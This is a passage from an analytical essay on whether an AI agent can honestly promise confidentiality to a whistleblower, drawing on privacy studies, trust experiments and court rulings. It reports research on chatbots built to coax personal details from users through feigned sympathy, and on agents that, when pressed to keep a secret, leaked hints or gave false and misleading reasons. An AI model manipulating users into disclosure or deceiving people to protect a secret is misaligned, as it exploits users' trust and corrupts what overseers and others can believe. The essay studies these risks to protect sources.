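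Editing also can't remove a clue that nobody has noticed. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) tested how much a careful reader could infer from a conversation. They used AI to write 240 conversations between a chatbot and troubled users, basing each user on a real profile from an American health survey. They instructed the model playing the user to keep personal information private by default. Another model then read each conversation and tried to guess 21 facts about the user, such as age, occupation and severity of depression.

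It found enough evidence to guess 33% to 41% of each profile, and its first guess was right about three-quarters of the time. All but one of the conversations revealed at least one sensitive fact about the user's mental health. The users were simulated, and real people might be more or less guarded.

A few facts could be enough for the hospital to identify the clerk. Suppose 60 employees had access to the invoices, and the agent's published findings implied three unrelated facts about the source, each true of a quarter of those employees. On average, only the clerk and about one other person would fit all three. The agent could therefore expose the clerk without ever revealing their name. The clerk could also expose themselves by chatting freely with an agent that turned out to work for the hospital.

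### A trial of chatbots built to extract information

The best evidence on whether people notice a malicious chatbot comes from Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*. They built 12 chatbots by combining three language models with four sets of instructions, and randomly assigned each of 502 people to talk to one. Participants believed the study was about their experience of using a chatbot, and learned its real purpose afterwards. Software counted the pieces of personal information each person gave, and the researchers checked a sample of its output by hand.

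A harmless version of the chatbot had no instruction to collect anything. A direct version openly asked for personal details. A benefit-first version dealt with the user's request before asking for them. A sympathetic version did the same, but also offered emotional support, told stories about other people's experiences, and assured users of confidentiality.

| Version | Personal information obtained | How much users trusted it | Confirmed cases of false information |
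|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Least, usually close to none | Baseline | 3 |
| Direct | Most, level with benefit-first | Less than harmless or sympathetic | 16 |
| Benefit-first | Most, level with direct | Less than harmless | 17 |
| Sympathetic | Less than direct, more than harmless | No significant difference from harmless | 4 |

The last column comes from a check on people who admitted giving the chatbot false details. For a sample of them, Zhan and colleagues compared the answers given to the chatbot with the recruitment site's records, and confirmed 40 cases. Many of these people had lied about facts the researchers could look up anyway, which suggests that they were reacting to the chatbot itself. One gave a false name and explained that it was "fictitious for safety reasons".

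Zhan and colleagues call the sympathetic strategy the most effective, although it collected less information than the two blunter versions. Those versions also made people suspicious. Participants showed discomfort in about a third of conversations with the direct version and a fifth of those with the benefit-first version. Nobody reported any with the sympathetic version, although a few people found its stories fake or unnecessary. Someone trying to identify a source would learn more from a few true details than from many invented ones.

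Zhan and colleagues recruited another 50 people and showed them an optional form that asked for personal details in return for a more personalised chat. Only 12 (24%) provided any, and at least four of those 12 gave false information. In the two chatbot groups used for comparison, 97.5% and 93% of people disclosed something. This is the trial's most striking comparison but also its weakest. People were not randomly assigned to the form or a chatbot, the two chatbots were the ones that drew out the most personal information of the 12, and mentioning a hobby in conversation counted as disclosure. Conversation probably draws out more than a form does, but the true effect may be smaller than these figures suggest.

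Most of what people gave away was mild, and the most common details were age, hobbies and country. The models were also small or old by the standards of late 2026. The largest one collected significantly more than the other two, and people didn't trust it any less, so a current model might collect even more.

The trial shows that how much people trust a chatbot can have little to do with whether they should. Trust should have fallen for all three versions that collected information. It fell for the two blunt versions but showed no clear drop for the sympathetic one, which asked for personal details about as often. People seem to have responded mainly to the chatbot's manners, though with roughly 125 people in each group, a small drop could have gone unnoticed.

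This puts an honest agent at a disadvantage. To investigate billing fraud, it would have to ask the clerk for dates, amounts and names, and it ought to warn the clerk of the dangers, so it would sound a lot like the direct version. But a hospital's agent used only to find out who was unhappy could be sympathetic for weeks.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) suggests that those weeks could be effective. It studied the early stage of romance scams, in which the scammer builds a relationship before asking for money. Participants exchanged messages for seven days with a human partner and with an AI that pretended to be human. Both partners followed the same instructions, and by the end participants trusted the AI more. They didn't know it was an AI, so we can't infer much from this about trust in an agent that is open about being one. The study does show that software can imitate well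 the friendly contact over time that earns many human reporters trust.

### Doing what a machine asks

Before language models, researchers studied obedience to machines mostly with robots. In a staged fire emergency, Robinette and colleagues (2016) found that all 26 participants followed a robot that was supposedly guiding them out, although half had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. Hanoch and colleagues (2021) had 180 students play a computer game in which each pump of a balloon earned money but might burst it. Students pumped more when a robot encouraged them than when they were alone or with a silent robot. Both studies are small and use machines quite unlike a modern agent, but the first suggests that people under pressure may ignore a bad record they have seen for themselves.

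Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, tested whether people would obey a rule that had no point. Each of the 977 American participants saw 20 coins on a screen, each worth ten cents. One coin disappeared every second until the participant pressed a button, and they kept whatever was left. A rule told them to wait until a minus sign changed to a plus, which took 12 seconds and cost them $1.20 of a possible $2. Participants knew there was no penalty for breaking it.

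The researchers told half of the participants that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and told the other half that another user of the recruitment site had chosen it. In the ChatGPT group, 64.3% obeyed the rule, compared with 63.9% in the other group. The sample was large enough to rule out a difference of more than 6.7 percentage points.

Trust does not explain why participants obeyed ChatGPT. They rated their trust in it slightly below the middle of the scale, and those who trusted it more were not noticeably more likely to obey. Participants also felt less close to ChatGPT than to another person (3.9 versus 5.7 on an 11-point scale).

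The experiment shows that a machine can get people to act against their own interests without first earning their trust, but it doesn't show that people see ChatGPT as an authority. In similar experiments, about half to two-thirds of people follow the rule no matter who set it. Some may have been obeying the researchers, who put the rule on the screen and were paying them. Others may just follow rules. The clerk would be responding to a request, with no experimenter involved, and would be risking a career instead of $1.20.

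The agent's record could also influence the clerk by showing how many other people have complied with its requests. Suri and colleagues asked participants whether they would follow a rule, depending on how many others did. When ChatGPT had set the rule, 44% said they would obey if no more than a fifth of other people did, and 66% if more than four-fifths did. Their answers could affect their pay, so they had some reason to take the question seriously.

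The agent tells the clerk that it exposed none of its earlier sources and that 40 people said yes. Even after deciding that the claim about safety is worthless, the clerk might find the number encouraging, because it makes handing over documents seem normal. Nobody knows how many people the agent approached to get those 40. If it wrote to 4,000, then 99% of them refused or never replied.

### Betting on a machine's honesty

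Economists measure trust with a game that involves a small real risk. One player receives some money and decides how much of it to send to a partner. The experimenter triples that amount, and the partner decides how much to return. A player who starts with $10 and sends it all gains money if the partner returns more than a third of the resulting $30, and loses money if the partner returns less.

*Do people trust generative AI, and is it trustworthy?* (Livingston, Rankich and Shen, 2024) sets out a plan for having people play this game with ChatGPT. According to Suri and colleagues' summary of the results, people sent ChatGPT 54% of their money on average, and 41% when they knew it had instructions to act selfishly.

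That second figure is hard to interpret as trust, because a selfish partner would keep everything and a player who took the warning seriously should have sent nothing. Some players may have doubted that ChatGPT would follow its instructions, or been curious enough about what it would do to risk a few dollars. Still, telling people plainly that a machine was working against them reduced what they risked by only about a quarter, so warning labels might protect sources less than one would hope.

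It is unclear whether people trust AI partners more or less than human ones. Suri and colleagues cite two trust-game studies in which people trusted AI at least as much as humans, and a study of job applicant screening in which people trusted human colleagues more. Nationality seems to matter. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compared about 600 people in Japan with about 600 in the United States. The Americans cooperated less with AI than with humans, while the Japanese participants treated both alike. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) found that making a chatbot more humanlike affected trust differently across countries.

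In most of these games, the AI plays for itself, whereas the clerk's agent acts for a principal. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* used a set-up closer to the clerk's case, in which ChatGPT sometimes made decisions on behalf of another participant. In all five games, people who knew they were dealing with ChatGPT made choices that lowered the players' earnings, and they showed less trust and cooperation than they did towards a human. This happened whether the other participant had chosen to hand over the decision or chance had assigned it to ChatGPT. So a newspaper that sent an agent to the clerk might receive less trust than its own reporter would.

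An agent's manner affects trust in these games as well as in conversation. *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* varied how warm and how competent an AI or human partner appeared, and attributed lower trust in AI to a lack of perceived warmth. The money people send to a partner is a better measure of trust than their answers on a questionnaire, because they lose the money if they are wrong. But if warmth can increase the amount people send, a dishonest agent can get more money by acting warm.

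A partner's behaviour may matter more to people than whether it is human or AI. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), people played in groups that included a player labelled as either human or AI. The group's behaviour predicted how much people cooperated, but the label didn't. This gives some hope that a good record could count in an agent's favour, provided people can observe it.

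### Whether people respond to a record

*Humans Adjust Trust Based on Experience, AI Prefers Humans Regardless* comes closest to testing this. Participants played 50 rounds of a trust game with reliable or unreliable partners, whom the researchers described as human or AI. Over time, people invested more in the reliable partners and less in the unreliable ones, even when they met a different partner in every round. They were therefore forming a view of partners in general. If sources do the same, one agent's betrayals could make them wary of every other agent.

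The participants learned from their own gains and losses over many rounds, but the clerk has to decide once, based on the agent's account of what happened to other people.

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) describes a test that uses a written record instead. Participants read logs of an agent doing everyday jobs, such as buying groceries and scheduling deliveries, over a simulated week, and rate their trust in it after days two, four and seven. In some logs the agent respects the user's wishes about when to ask for permission, and in others it keeps acting without the approval the user wanted. The work always turns out correctly, so any change in trust should be due to how the agent treated the user. A similar test could show people the history of an agent that works with sources. However, the participants in this test are judging an agent that someone else uses, and nothing happens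 to them if they are wrong.

No published experiment appears to have put people in real danger of retaliation at an AI agent's request, probably because doing so would be unethical. Nor does any appear to have varied an agent's record of protecting sources and measured who came forward, though this would be fairly easy to do with hypothetical cases. Researchers could show hospital employees the same request from an agent with no record, one that claims to have protected its sources in 40 cases, and one whose 40 cases an outside auditor has checked. If the second agent persuaded people as well as the third, that would suggest that they were responding to the number whether or not it had been checked.

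Hypothetical answers would still be an imperfect guide, because people can be braver in a questionnaire than at work. A laboratory game could be a slightly better guide. One player could hold evidence against an "employer" who could take away that player's earnings, and an AI agent could offer to pass the evidence on, with some chance of revealing who supplied it. Players would risk losing real money, though perhaps $20 at most.

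It is hard to predict whether real danger would make people more or less careful. The students' objections to AI in job interviews suggest that people would become more careful as the stakes rose. But Robinette's participants, who thought the building was on fire, followed a robot that half of them had just seen fail. They may have done so because they had only seconds to decide, whereas a source can usually take days. An agent that told the clerk to hurry would take away that advantage.

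## Whether an AI agent can keep a promise of confidentiality

A clerk who took a few days to decide could use them to work out what the agent's promise covers. For "your name is safe with me" to be true, the agent must not reveal the name, its principal and developer must not misuse it, nobody must steal it, and no court must be able to demand it. The agent's behaviour determines only the first of these conditions. If each had a 95% chance of holding, independently of the others, there would be an 81% chance that all four held.

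### What agents do when people question them

Someone looking for the clerk would probably question the agent eventually. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) tested what agents do when others keep asking about something they learned in confidence.

In one simulation, employees of a company communicate on Slack, and four of them let their personal AI agents decide who will work on which of two tasks. Alice and Carol, both data scientists, must take one task each, and one of the tasks involves working with Bob. Both privately refuse to work with him because of repeated harassment and sexist comments, which their agents learn from messages to trusted colleagues. Both are much better prepared for the task with Bob, so their agents have no good professional reason to ask for the other one. The agent chairing the discussion asks anyone who turns down a task for "the actual obstacle".

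An agent in this position can't simultaneously be honest, keep the secret and get its user the task she wants. It can mislead the others, reveal the reason, refuse to explain or give in. Nobody tells it to deceive anyone. The table gives the results for seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with 140 agents at each level of instruction.

| Instruction about confidentiality | Revealed the wish to avoid Bob | Made false claims | Misled others using only true statements | Revealed that their user was unprepared for the other task |
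|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 21% | 38% | 25% |
| Don't reveal or hint at anything shared privately | 29% | 29% | 47% | 12% |
| Strong and specific | 1% | 28% | 41% | 16% |

A strong instruction almost eliminated disclosure of the main secret, which is encouraging for the clerk, but two of the 140 agents still revealed it. An agent that leaked at that rate each time someone pressed it this hard would have a 44% chance of leaking at least once in 40 such cases. The true rate for agents that handle sources could be much higher or lower, because all these results come from one invented scenario and some models showed signs of suspecting a test.

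The agents that leaked under the middle instruction mostly did so by hinting. Before posting a message, they tended to check whether it contained a name, but not what a reader could infer from it. A typical message, posted in a channel that Bob could read, called the pairing on that task "a hard constraint". Taraz and colleagues read the reasoning of 38 agents that leaked. Each leak had a procedural trigger, such as an approaching deadline, a proposal to flip a coin, or a direct yes-or-no question.

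A hospital's lawyer could use the same pressures. Suppose the lawyer asked the agent about each member of the accounts staff in turn. If the agent truthfully said that each of the others was not the source but declined to comment on the clerk, it would identify the clerk. To avoid this, it would have to give the same refusal about everyone, starting with the first question.

Secrecy also made the agents less honest. Under the middle instruction, 135 of the 140 agents tried to keep their user away from Bob, and 107 of those 135 gave false or misleading reasons. Although some sources might welcome an agent that lied to protect them, the clerk would have less reason to believe what such an agent said, including the figure of 40. Twenty agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that a claim was false before making it, and 18 of them then argued themselves out of the doubt. Adding an order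 never to lie on Alice's behalf had almost no effect. With it, 30 of 100 agents made false claims, compared with 28 without it.

Agents could keep a secret honestly. The other 28 showed no deception, mostly because they declined to explain themselves. But this stalled the work, and only 16 of the 70 runs at this level ended with both tasks properly staffed. An investigative agent would face a similar choice if an editor refused to run a story without knowing where the documents came from. If its principal judged it by published stories, the agent might find a reason to say more than it should.

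The last column of the table may matter most to the clerk. Alice's agent learned from the same private conversation that she was unprepared and that she wanted to avoid Bob. But agents treated her lack of preparation as ordinary work information, and even the strongest instruction did little to protect it. An agent might likewise see no harm in mentioning the month when the false invoices began. The clerk would do better to list the facts that could identify them than to ask for confidentiality in general.

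Taraz and colleagues also tested two models that outsiders can't download. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made no deceptive statement in 11 of 20 cases but tended to disclose more, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rarely disclosed the secret but often misled people. If a newspaper switched its agent from one of these models to the other, the agent could become more likely to disclose secrets or to mislead people, while its record stayed the same.

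### What the principal and developer can do

Sources have lost their anonymity even when the person who promised it tried to keep the promise. In 1982 Dan Cohen gave reporters at two Minnesota newspapers documents that would embarrass a political candidate, and they promised not to name him. Their editors overruled them and printed his name, and his employer fired him the same day. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent him from suing over the broken promise, and he eventually won $200,000. The reporters would still have had clean records, because their editors were the ones who broke the promise. An agent's principal could overrule it even more easily, since the principal can usually read the agent's files and rewrite its instructions.

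Unless the principal runs the model on its own machines, the clerk's messages also pass through computers belonging to the developer or a cloud company. What those companies may do with the messages depends largely on whether the principal has a consumer account or a business contract.

Consumer terms tend to let AI companies use and disclose chats. Halgand-Mishra's *Whistleblowers, Stop Talking to Generative AI Chatbots* cites a Stanford study which found that six American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) all use chats to train their models by default. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026), OpenAI argued in August that its terms expressly tell users it may disclose their prompts to third parties. People may also read the chats. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports on a proposed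 class action alleging that workers at outside companies review millions of ChatGPT conversations without users' consent. No court has yet decided whether that is true.

Business contracts usually promise more confidentiality. The law firm Debevoise writes in *Judge Rakoff Issues Written Opinion that AI-Generated Documents Are Not Protected* (2026) that business tools don't train on customers' data and generally don't share it except in extraordinary circumstances. Another firm, HSF Kramer, says many of these contracts still let the AI provider disclose information in response to legal requests.

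A newspaper would presumably pay for a business contract, but the clerk cannot see it and might be unable to enforce it without being a party to it. The agent may not know the contract's terms either. An amateur operator might have only consumer accounts, and one who switched between companies, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, would leave part of the file with each company.

Keeping documents on a local drive doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes a ruling of 2 December 2026 in *Airbnb v. Tillman*. Alan Tillman, who was defending himself in a trademark case, gave an AI agent tied to his ChatGPT account access to Airbnb's confidential files. He argued that he had never uploaded anything, because the files had stayed on his own drive. Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled that giving the agent access counted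 as submitting the files to it, so he had broken a court order that required him to certify certain safeguards in writing first. The ruling interprets only that order, but a newsroom that lets an agent read a folder of leaked documents may be sharing them with the developer in much the same way.

### When the company that holds the secrets goes bankrupt

Control of stored conversations can pass to someone the user never dealt with. Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Some of its characters had presented themselves as therapists and promised confidentiality. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a test in which one wrote, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me. That's a promise." A complaint by the Consumer Federation of America (2025) includes a transcript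 in which another "therapist" assured a user of confidentiality after falsely claiming to have worked in therapy since 1999. Like the clerk's agent, the character offered both a promise and a record that the user couldn't check.

The US Trustee's office, which oversees bankruptcies for the Justice Department, told the court that Character.AI's actual policy allowed the company to transfer personal information if it sold the business. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the company had updated the policy on 1 July, while it was looking for a buyer. The policy also said that the company did not sell personal information for money.

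Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale of Character.AI users' data. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to minors. Along with the chats, the buyer would get users' profiles and internet addresses, and risk scores for users whom the company had flagged. The states also complained that the proposed contract did not require the buyer to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data. Before this contract became public, Sydney Saubestre, a privacy analyst, told Smalley that the policy would continue to bind a buyer, although customers could consent to changes.

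On 2 December, the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction for its platform with a bid of over $32 million. Lawyers had set up the buyer less than three weeks earlier. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), users' information will move with the platform so that they can keep using their accounts, characters and chat histories. The terms exclude the accounts and data of anyone under 18. The company insists that this is not a sale to a data buyer, since the new owner will keep the service running. As of 5 December, the platform and data had not been transferred. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete it around the end of the month.

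The buyer is also getting the AI models, and excluding a user's chats from the sale doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them. Jones points out that models can retain personal information from their training data and that others can sometimes recover it. In two earlier cases, American regulators ordered companies to destroy models they had built from improperly obtained data.

An investigations company could go bankrupt too. Its files on sources might be among its most valuable assets, and the people running the sale would owe duties to its creditors. A judge can restrict what the buyer receives, and in Character.AI's case the US Trustee appointed an ombudsman to advise on privacy. These safeguards might well protect the clerk, but they would depend on people who never promised the clerk anything.

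Thieves could also steal confidential information. The hackers who targeted P3 Global Intel apparently broke into a database, but thieves might not have to do that with an AI agent. Taraz and colleagues cite research in which agents under attack often revealed sensitive information about their tasks. Encryption and hardware that proves what software it is running can reduce how many people can read a stored name.

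### What a court can demand

Privilege is a legal right to keep certain communications from being demanded as evidence. In February 2026, an American judge considered for the first time whether it covers a defendant's conversations with a public AI tool. Prosecutors had charged Bradley Heppner, a company executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was a target of the investigation, he used Anthropic's Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself. His lawyers hadn't asked him to. When the FBI searched his home, it seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges, and his lawyers tried to stop the government from reading them.

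Judge Jed Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, ruled that the government could read them. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and Rakoff found that the exchanges fell short on each part of that definition:

- **No lawyer took part.** Claude is not a lawyer, and recognised privileges require "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client.
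- **The exchanges were not confidential.** The version of Anthropic's privacy policy that Rakoff quoted, from February 2025, allowed the company to train on chats and to disclose personal data in connection with disputes, even without a subpoena.
- **Heppner was not seeking legal advice from Claude.** Rakoff found this a closer call, because Heppner meant to discuss the results with his lawyers. But they had not told him to use Claude, which disclaims giving legal advice.

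Heppner also relied on the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Rakoff held that the doctrine is meant to protect lawyers' thinking and did not apply because Heppner had acted on his own.

According to a footnote in the ruling, even if Heppner's input included privileged information from his lawyers, he gave up the privilege by sharing it with Claude. So if the clerk had already seen a lawyer and asked a chatbot to explain the advice, the hospital might later be able to demand both the question and the advice.

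Courts in several civil cases have been more protective, though all of them were applying the work-product doctrine.

| Ruling in 2026 | Who had used an AI tool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Warner v. Gilbarco*, federal court in Michigan, 10 February | An employee suing without a lawyer | Protected |
| *Morgan v. V2X*, federal court in Colorado, 30 March | An employee suing without a lawyer | Protected, but the employee had to name the tool |
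| *Tate v. Legacy*, Texas Business Court, 3 June | A litigant with lawyers | Mostly protected |
| *Assini v. Hayward*, New York state court, 4 June | A defendant without a lawyer | The judge blocked a subpoena to OpenAI |

People usually lose attorney-client privilege if they share a communication with an outsider, but they lose work-product protection only if they show the material to an opponent or make it much easier for an opponent to get. Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker Of Court Rulings On Legal Privilege And Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026) reports that the court in *Morgan* thought information in an AI tool was very unlikely to reach an opponent. The judge in *Warner* reasoned that AI programs are "tools, not persons".

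Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT*, call *Heppner* an outlier that the civil courts have confined to its facts: a defendant who had lawyers but used a consumer tool without telling them. They add that *Heppner* and *Warner* differ more in their circumstances than in their law. This seems right about work product, but none of the civil rulings contradicts Rakoff's conclusion that talking to Claude is not talking to a lawyer.

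*Assini* is the most encouraging of these rulings for someone worried about a developer's records. The plaintiffs sought from OpenAI everything the defendant had used ChatGPT to draft, and Justice Rhonda Fischer refused. She wrote that it was "entirely reasonable for a person to expect some privacy" when using such tools. Federal judges in a copyright case against OpenAI, however, ordered the company to hand over users' logs. In May 2025, a judge in that case also ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted. A court could likewise forbid an agent's principal from deleting the clerk's name, whatever the agent had promised.

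None of the protective rulings would cover an ordinary tip, because they protect a person's preparation for a lawsuit, but the clerk is giving documents to someone else's agent for an investigation. The clerk might have a better claim if they were preparing their own case under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue over fraud against the US government. Even then, showing the hospital's invoices to an AI tool would not make them protected.

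If the agent worked for a law firm, confidentiality would depend largely on whom the firm represented. A clerk who contacted the agent to get legal advice from the firm would have a fair claim to privilege. Rakoff accepted that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent. But if the firm represented an insurer that was suing the hospital, the clerk would be a witness, not a client. The firm might be able to withhold its notes from the hospital, but the clerk couldn't stop the firm from using them.

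### Whether conversations with AI should be privileged

Some people want the law to create a privilege for conversations with AI. They mainly argue that people speak more openly when nobody can use their words against them, and that many who ask a chatbot about a legal or psychological problem can't afford a professional. Courts have created privileges before. In 1996, the US Supreme Court recognised one for psychotherapy, partly because almost every state already had one. On this view, conversations with an AI system that does part of a therapist's or lawyer's job should get part of the same protection.

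Robbins, in *Against an AI Privilege*, which Rakoff cites, replies that the law protects relationships, not functions. A calculator can do some of an accountant's work, but nobody proposes a privilege for calculators. According to Robbins, every recognised privilege involves a trusting human relationship, a recipient with an enforceable duty of secrecy, a communication made for a protected purpose, and a public benefit that outweighs the lost evidence. Conversations with AI involve no licensed professional who could be disciplined. They also mix many purposes, and there is no good evidence that a privilege would make people more candid.

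Robbins also expects a privilege to cause harm. People could pass incriminating material through a chatbot to hide it, and companies could use the privilege to keep regulators from seeing how their systems behave. Robbins prefers laws that limit how long companies keep sensitive conversations and how they use them, and that still let judges order disclosure in serious cases.

Some evidence supports Robbins's point about candour. Tran and colleagues found that people told ChatGPT about their health and money even though they doubted that their chats would stay private, so a privilege might not change much for ordinary users. It would probably matter more to sources. Fear of retaliation was among the most common deterrents in Beri and Baker's cases, and a source who expected their employer to obtain the conversation would have good reason to keep quiet.

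The worry about corporate secrecy seems easier to address. A law could give the privilege to the user alone, so that a company couldn't invoke it against a regulator. But even a well-designed privilege would protect the clerk only from legal demands, and wouldn't stop a principal from selling the name or an agent from hinting at it. The clerk can also already talk to a lawyer under an established privilege, which makes a new one for agents harder to justify.

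### Whether shield laws would cover an agent

Reporter's privilege is a journalist's right to refuse to identify a source or hand over unpublished material. In the United States, it is weaker than many sources probably assume. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not excuse reporters from testifying to a grand jury. Some lower courts have recognised a limited privilege in other settings, and most states have shield laws, which protect journalists, but Congress has never passed one. The journalist James Risen refused to identify a source, and a federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Sterling* (2013) that he had no privilege to do so in a criminal trial. He stayed out of jail because prosecutors decided not to call him to testify.

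State shield laws are of limited use in federal court, where judges apply federal rules on privilege in criminal cases and in cases about federal law. False bills to Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, would be a federal matter, so even a strong shield law in the clerk's state might not protect the clerk.

Courts do not appear to have decided whether a shield law covers material that an AI agent gathered for a newsroom. Robbins writes that the protection attaches to the journalist's function, "not to a tool the journalist uses". An agent therefore probably could not claim the privilege for itself, but its editor might be able to. California's law, for example, protects people "connected with or employed upon" a newspaper when they refuse to reveal a source or unpublished information obtained while gathering news. An editor who assigned the agent to the story and supervised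 its work would seem to qualify, much as if the agent were a tape recorder. The claim would be weaker if no journalist had known about the agent's conversation with the source until the subpoena arrived, and weakest if the agent published its own stories without a human editor.

The privilege also usually belongs to the journalist, not the source, so the newspaper could give it up. Investigators may not need the newspaper's cooperation. In 2013, the Associated Press revealed that the Justice Department had secretly obtained records for more than 20 of its telephone lines. A developer that stores an agent's messages could receive a similar demand. It is not a news organisation, and it might have little reason to fight the demand on behalf of a source it does not know.

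Agents are also at a disadvantage compared with reporters because their memories are stored in files. A reporter can remember a name without writing it down, and a judge who wants the name then has to persuade or jail the reporter. With an agent, the judge can order the newspaper or the developer to produce the files, and a technician can copy them even if the agent refuses.

### The Signals Network's warning

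Delphine Halgand-Mishra runs The Signals Network, which has supported hundreds of whistleblowers and journalists' sources. She advises anyone thinking of disclosing sensitive information in the public interest to avoid AI chatbots altogether. She worries that companies might train on chats and that courts might order companies to produce them. An employer trying to identify a whistleblower could ask for the logs, and showing the conversation to a lawyer afterwards wouldn't necessarily protect it.

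She also recalls that in the mid-2000s Yahoo helped the Chinese government identify activists who used its services, and that the government imprisoned them. An AI company may know far more about its users than an email provider did. Halgand-Mishra recommends encrypted messaging apps such as Signal and, above all, an expert lawyer.

When one of her colleagues posed as a whistleblower, ChatGPT gave much the same warning, including that the chat "should not be treated as a secure whistleblowing channel". ChatGPT behaved better than Character.AI's therapists, though a user who didn't ask might never have seen the warning.

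Halgand-Mishra acknowledges the irony that several whistleblowers found her organisation because ChatGPT recommended it. If they had followed her advice strictly, they might not have found help as quickly. A narrower rule would let the clerk use a personal device to ask a chatbot which organisations support whistleblowers, without mentioning the hospital or the invoices. This would still leave a record of the question. Halgand-Mishra has an interest in her own advice, since her organisation offers the kind of human help she recommends, but the dangers she describes don't depend on her word. *Heppner* and the order to produce OpenAI's logs are on the public record.

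Her warning concerns chatbots that people approach for advice. An agent working for a newspaper could have a better contract, an editor with a claim to reporter's privilege, and a policy of deleting files. But the clerk can't confirm any of this from the agent's message, and until they can, the warning applies to the agent too.

### What 40 clean cases say about the promise

The agent's record bears most directly on whether it would reveal the clerk's name, if people seriously questioned it about the earlier sources. An agent that nobody has pressed with a deadline or a yes-or-no question could have 40 clean cases and still behave like the agents in *Trilemma*.

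The principal needs a record of its own. The clerk could ask whether the principal had ever overruled a promise to a source, how many subpoenas it had received, and how many it had fought. A newspaper with a long history of going to court for its sources has shown that it is willing to spend money to protect them. That history would be much less reassuring to sources if the newspaper went bankrupt.

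Forty cases without a leak are very weak evidence about the risk of theft. If none of them led to a subpoena, they are no evidence of how a court would rule. A judge deciding whether to order disclosure would look at the law, the contract and the type of case, and the agent's past discretion would probably be irrelevant. A good reputation could even increase the risk of exposure, because prosecutors, employers and thieves are more likely to go after an agent's files if they know that many whistleblowers have confided in it.

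An honest agent would therefore have to promise less than "your name is safe with me". It could promise not to reveal the name, and identify an editor who had agreed to the same terms. It could also say how long the developer would keep the messages, and that a court might still obtain any that had not been deleted. The clerk could check most of this with the editor before telling the agent anything.

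## When it is legitimate to use a reputation to ask for a risk

Even if the accounts clerk checked with the editor and everything the agent had said was true, it could still be wrong for the agent to use its good record to ask the clerk to risk a career. An invented reputation is as effective as a real one at getting people to do what its holder wants, for as long as they believe it. To earn a reputation legitimately, the holder must have behaved as the record says. Even then, the holder can misuse it. Jason Leopold had earned his standing as a reporter, but he used it to back a promise to protect Natalie Edwards that nobody in his position could have kept.

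### The case for letting an agent ask

The argument that an agent may sometimes ask for a serious risk goes roughly as follows:

1. A person may accept a serious risk at someone else's request if they understand the risk, know who is asking and for whom, and have good evidence that the other side will keep its promises.
2. A reputation can supply that evidence.
3. An AI agent can have such a reputation.
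4. An agent can therefore use its reputation legitimately to ask for a serious risk.

Medicine already accepts something like the first premise. Hospitals openly appeal for living kidney donors, although the operation has no medical benefit for the donor. This seems acceptable because donors learn the dangers first and can change their minds. American transplant centres must also give each donor an independent advocate, who looks after the donor's interests rather than the recipient's. It would be odd to let people risk surgery to help a stranger but not let them risk their jobs to stop a fraud.

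A surgeon's record can't show whether a particular donor has understood the operation. Similarly, the clerk can't learn from the agent's 40 clean cases who is paying for the investigation, or what the hospital could do to an employee who copied its files. Those cases are some evidence that the agent keeps names secret, though weaker evidence than they look. The conclusion is only that an agent *can* use a reputation legitimately, not that any agent has yet earned one.

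People who favour letting agents ask others to take risks can argue that some wrongdoing goes unreported because nobody is there to listen. The source of the Panama Papers wrote to reporters at two large newspapers and got no reply, whereas an agent could answer every message within minutes. Many towns have no reporter with time to study a hospital's bills. An agent may also be easier to refuse than a person, as suggested by the students who skipped questions only when an AI interviewer asked them.

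These benefits depend on somebody using what the sources provide. Suppose an agent persuades 100 people to hand over evidence, but its newspaper has enough editors and lawyers for only ten investigations. Unless someone else investigates the other 90 cases, those 90 people have put themselves in danger for nothing. A human reporter can recruit only so many sources, which keeps the number roughly in line with what the newspaper can handle. Somebody would have to set a similar limit for an agent.

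The harm would grow with the number of sources too. If one source in 20 loses a job, a reporter who recruits 20 sources over a career can expect one of them to lose a job, while an agent that recruits 2,000 can expect 100 to. The public might still gain overall, but patients and taxpayers would get most of the benefit while the sources took the risk. A large public benefit is a good reason to ask the clerk, but the agent would still need the clerk's informed agreement.

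### Who may ask for a sacrifice

Opponents can accept all of this and still object to an agent doing the asking. On their view, only someone who shares the danger, or whom the source can hold to account, may ask the source to make a sacrifice. An agent can't share the danger or be held to account, so it may not ask, however good its record is.

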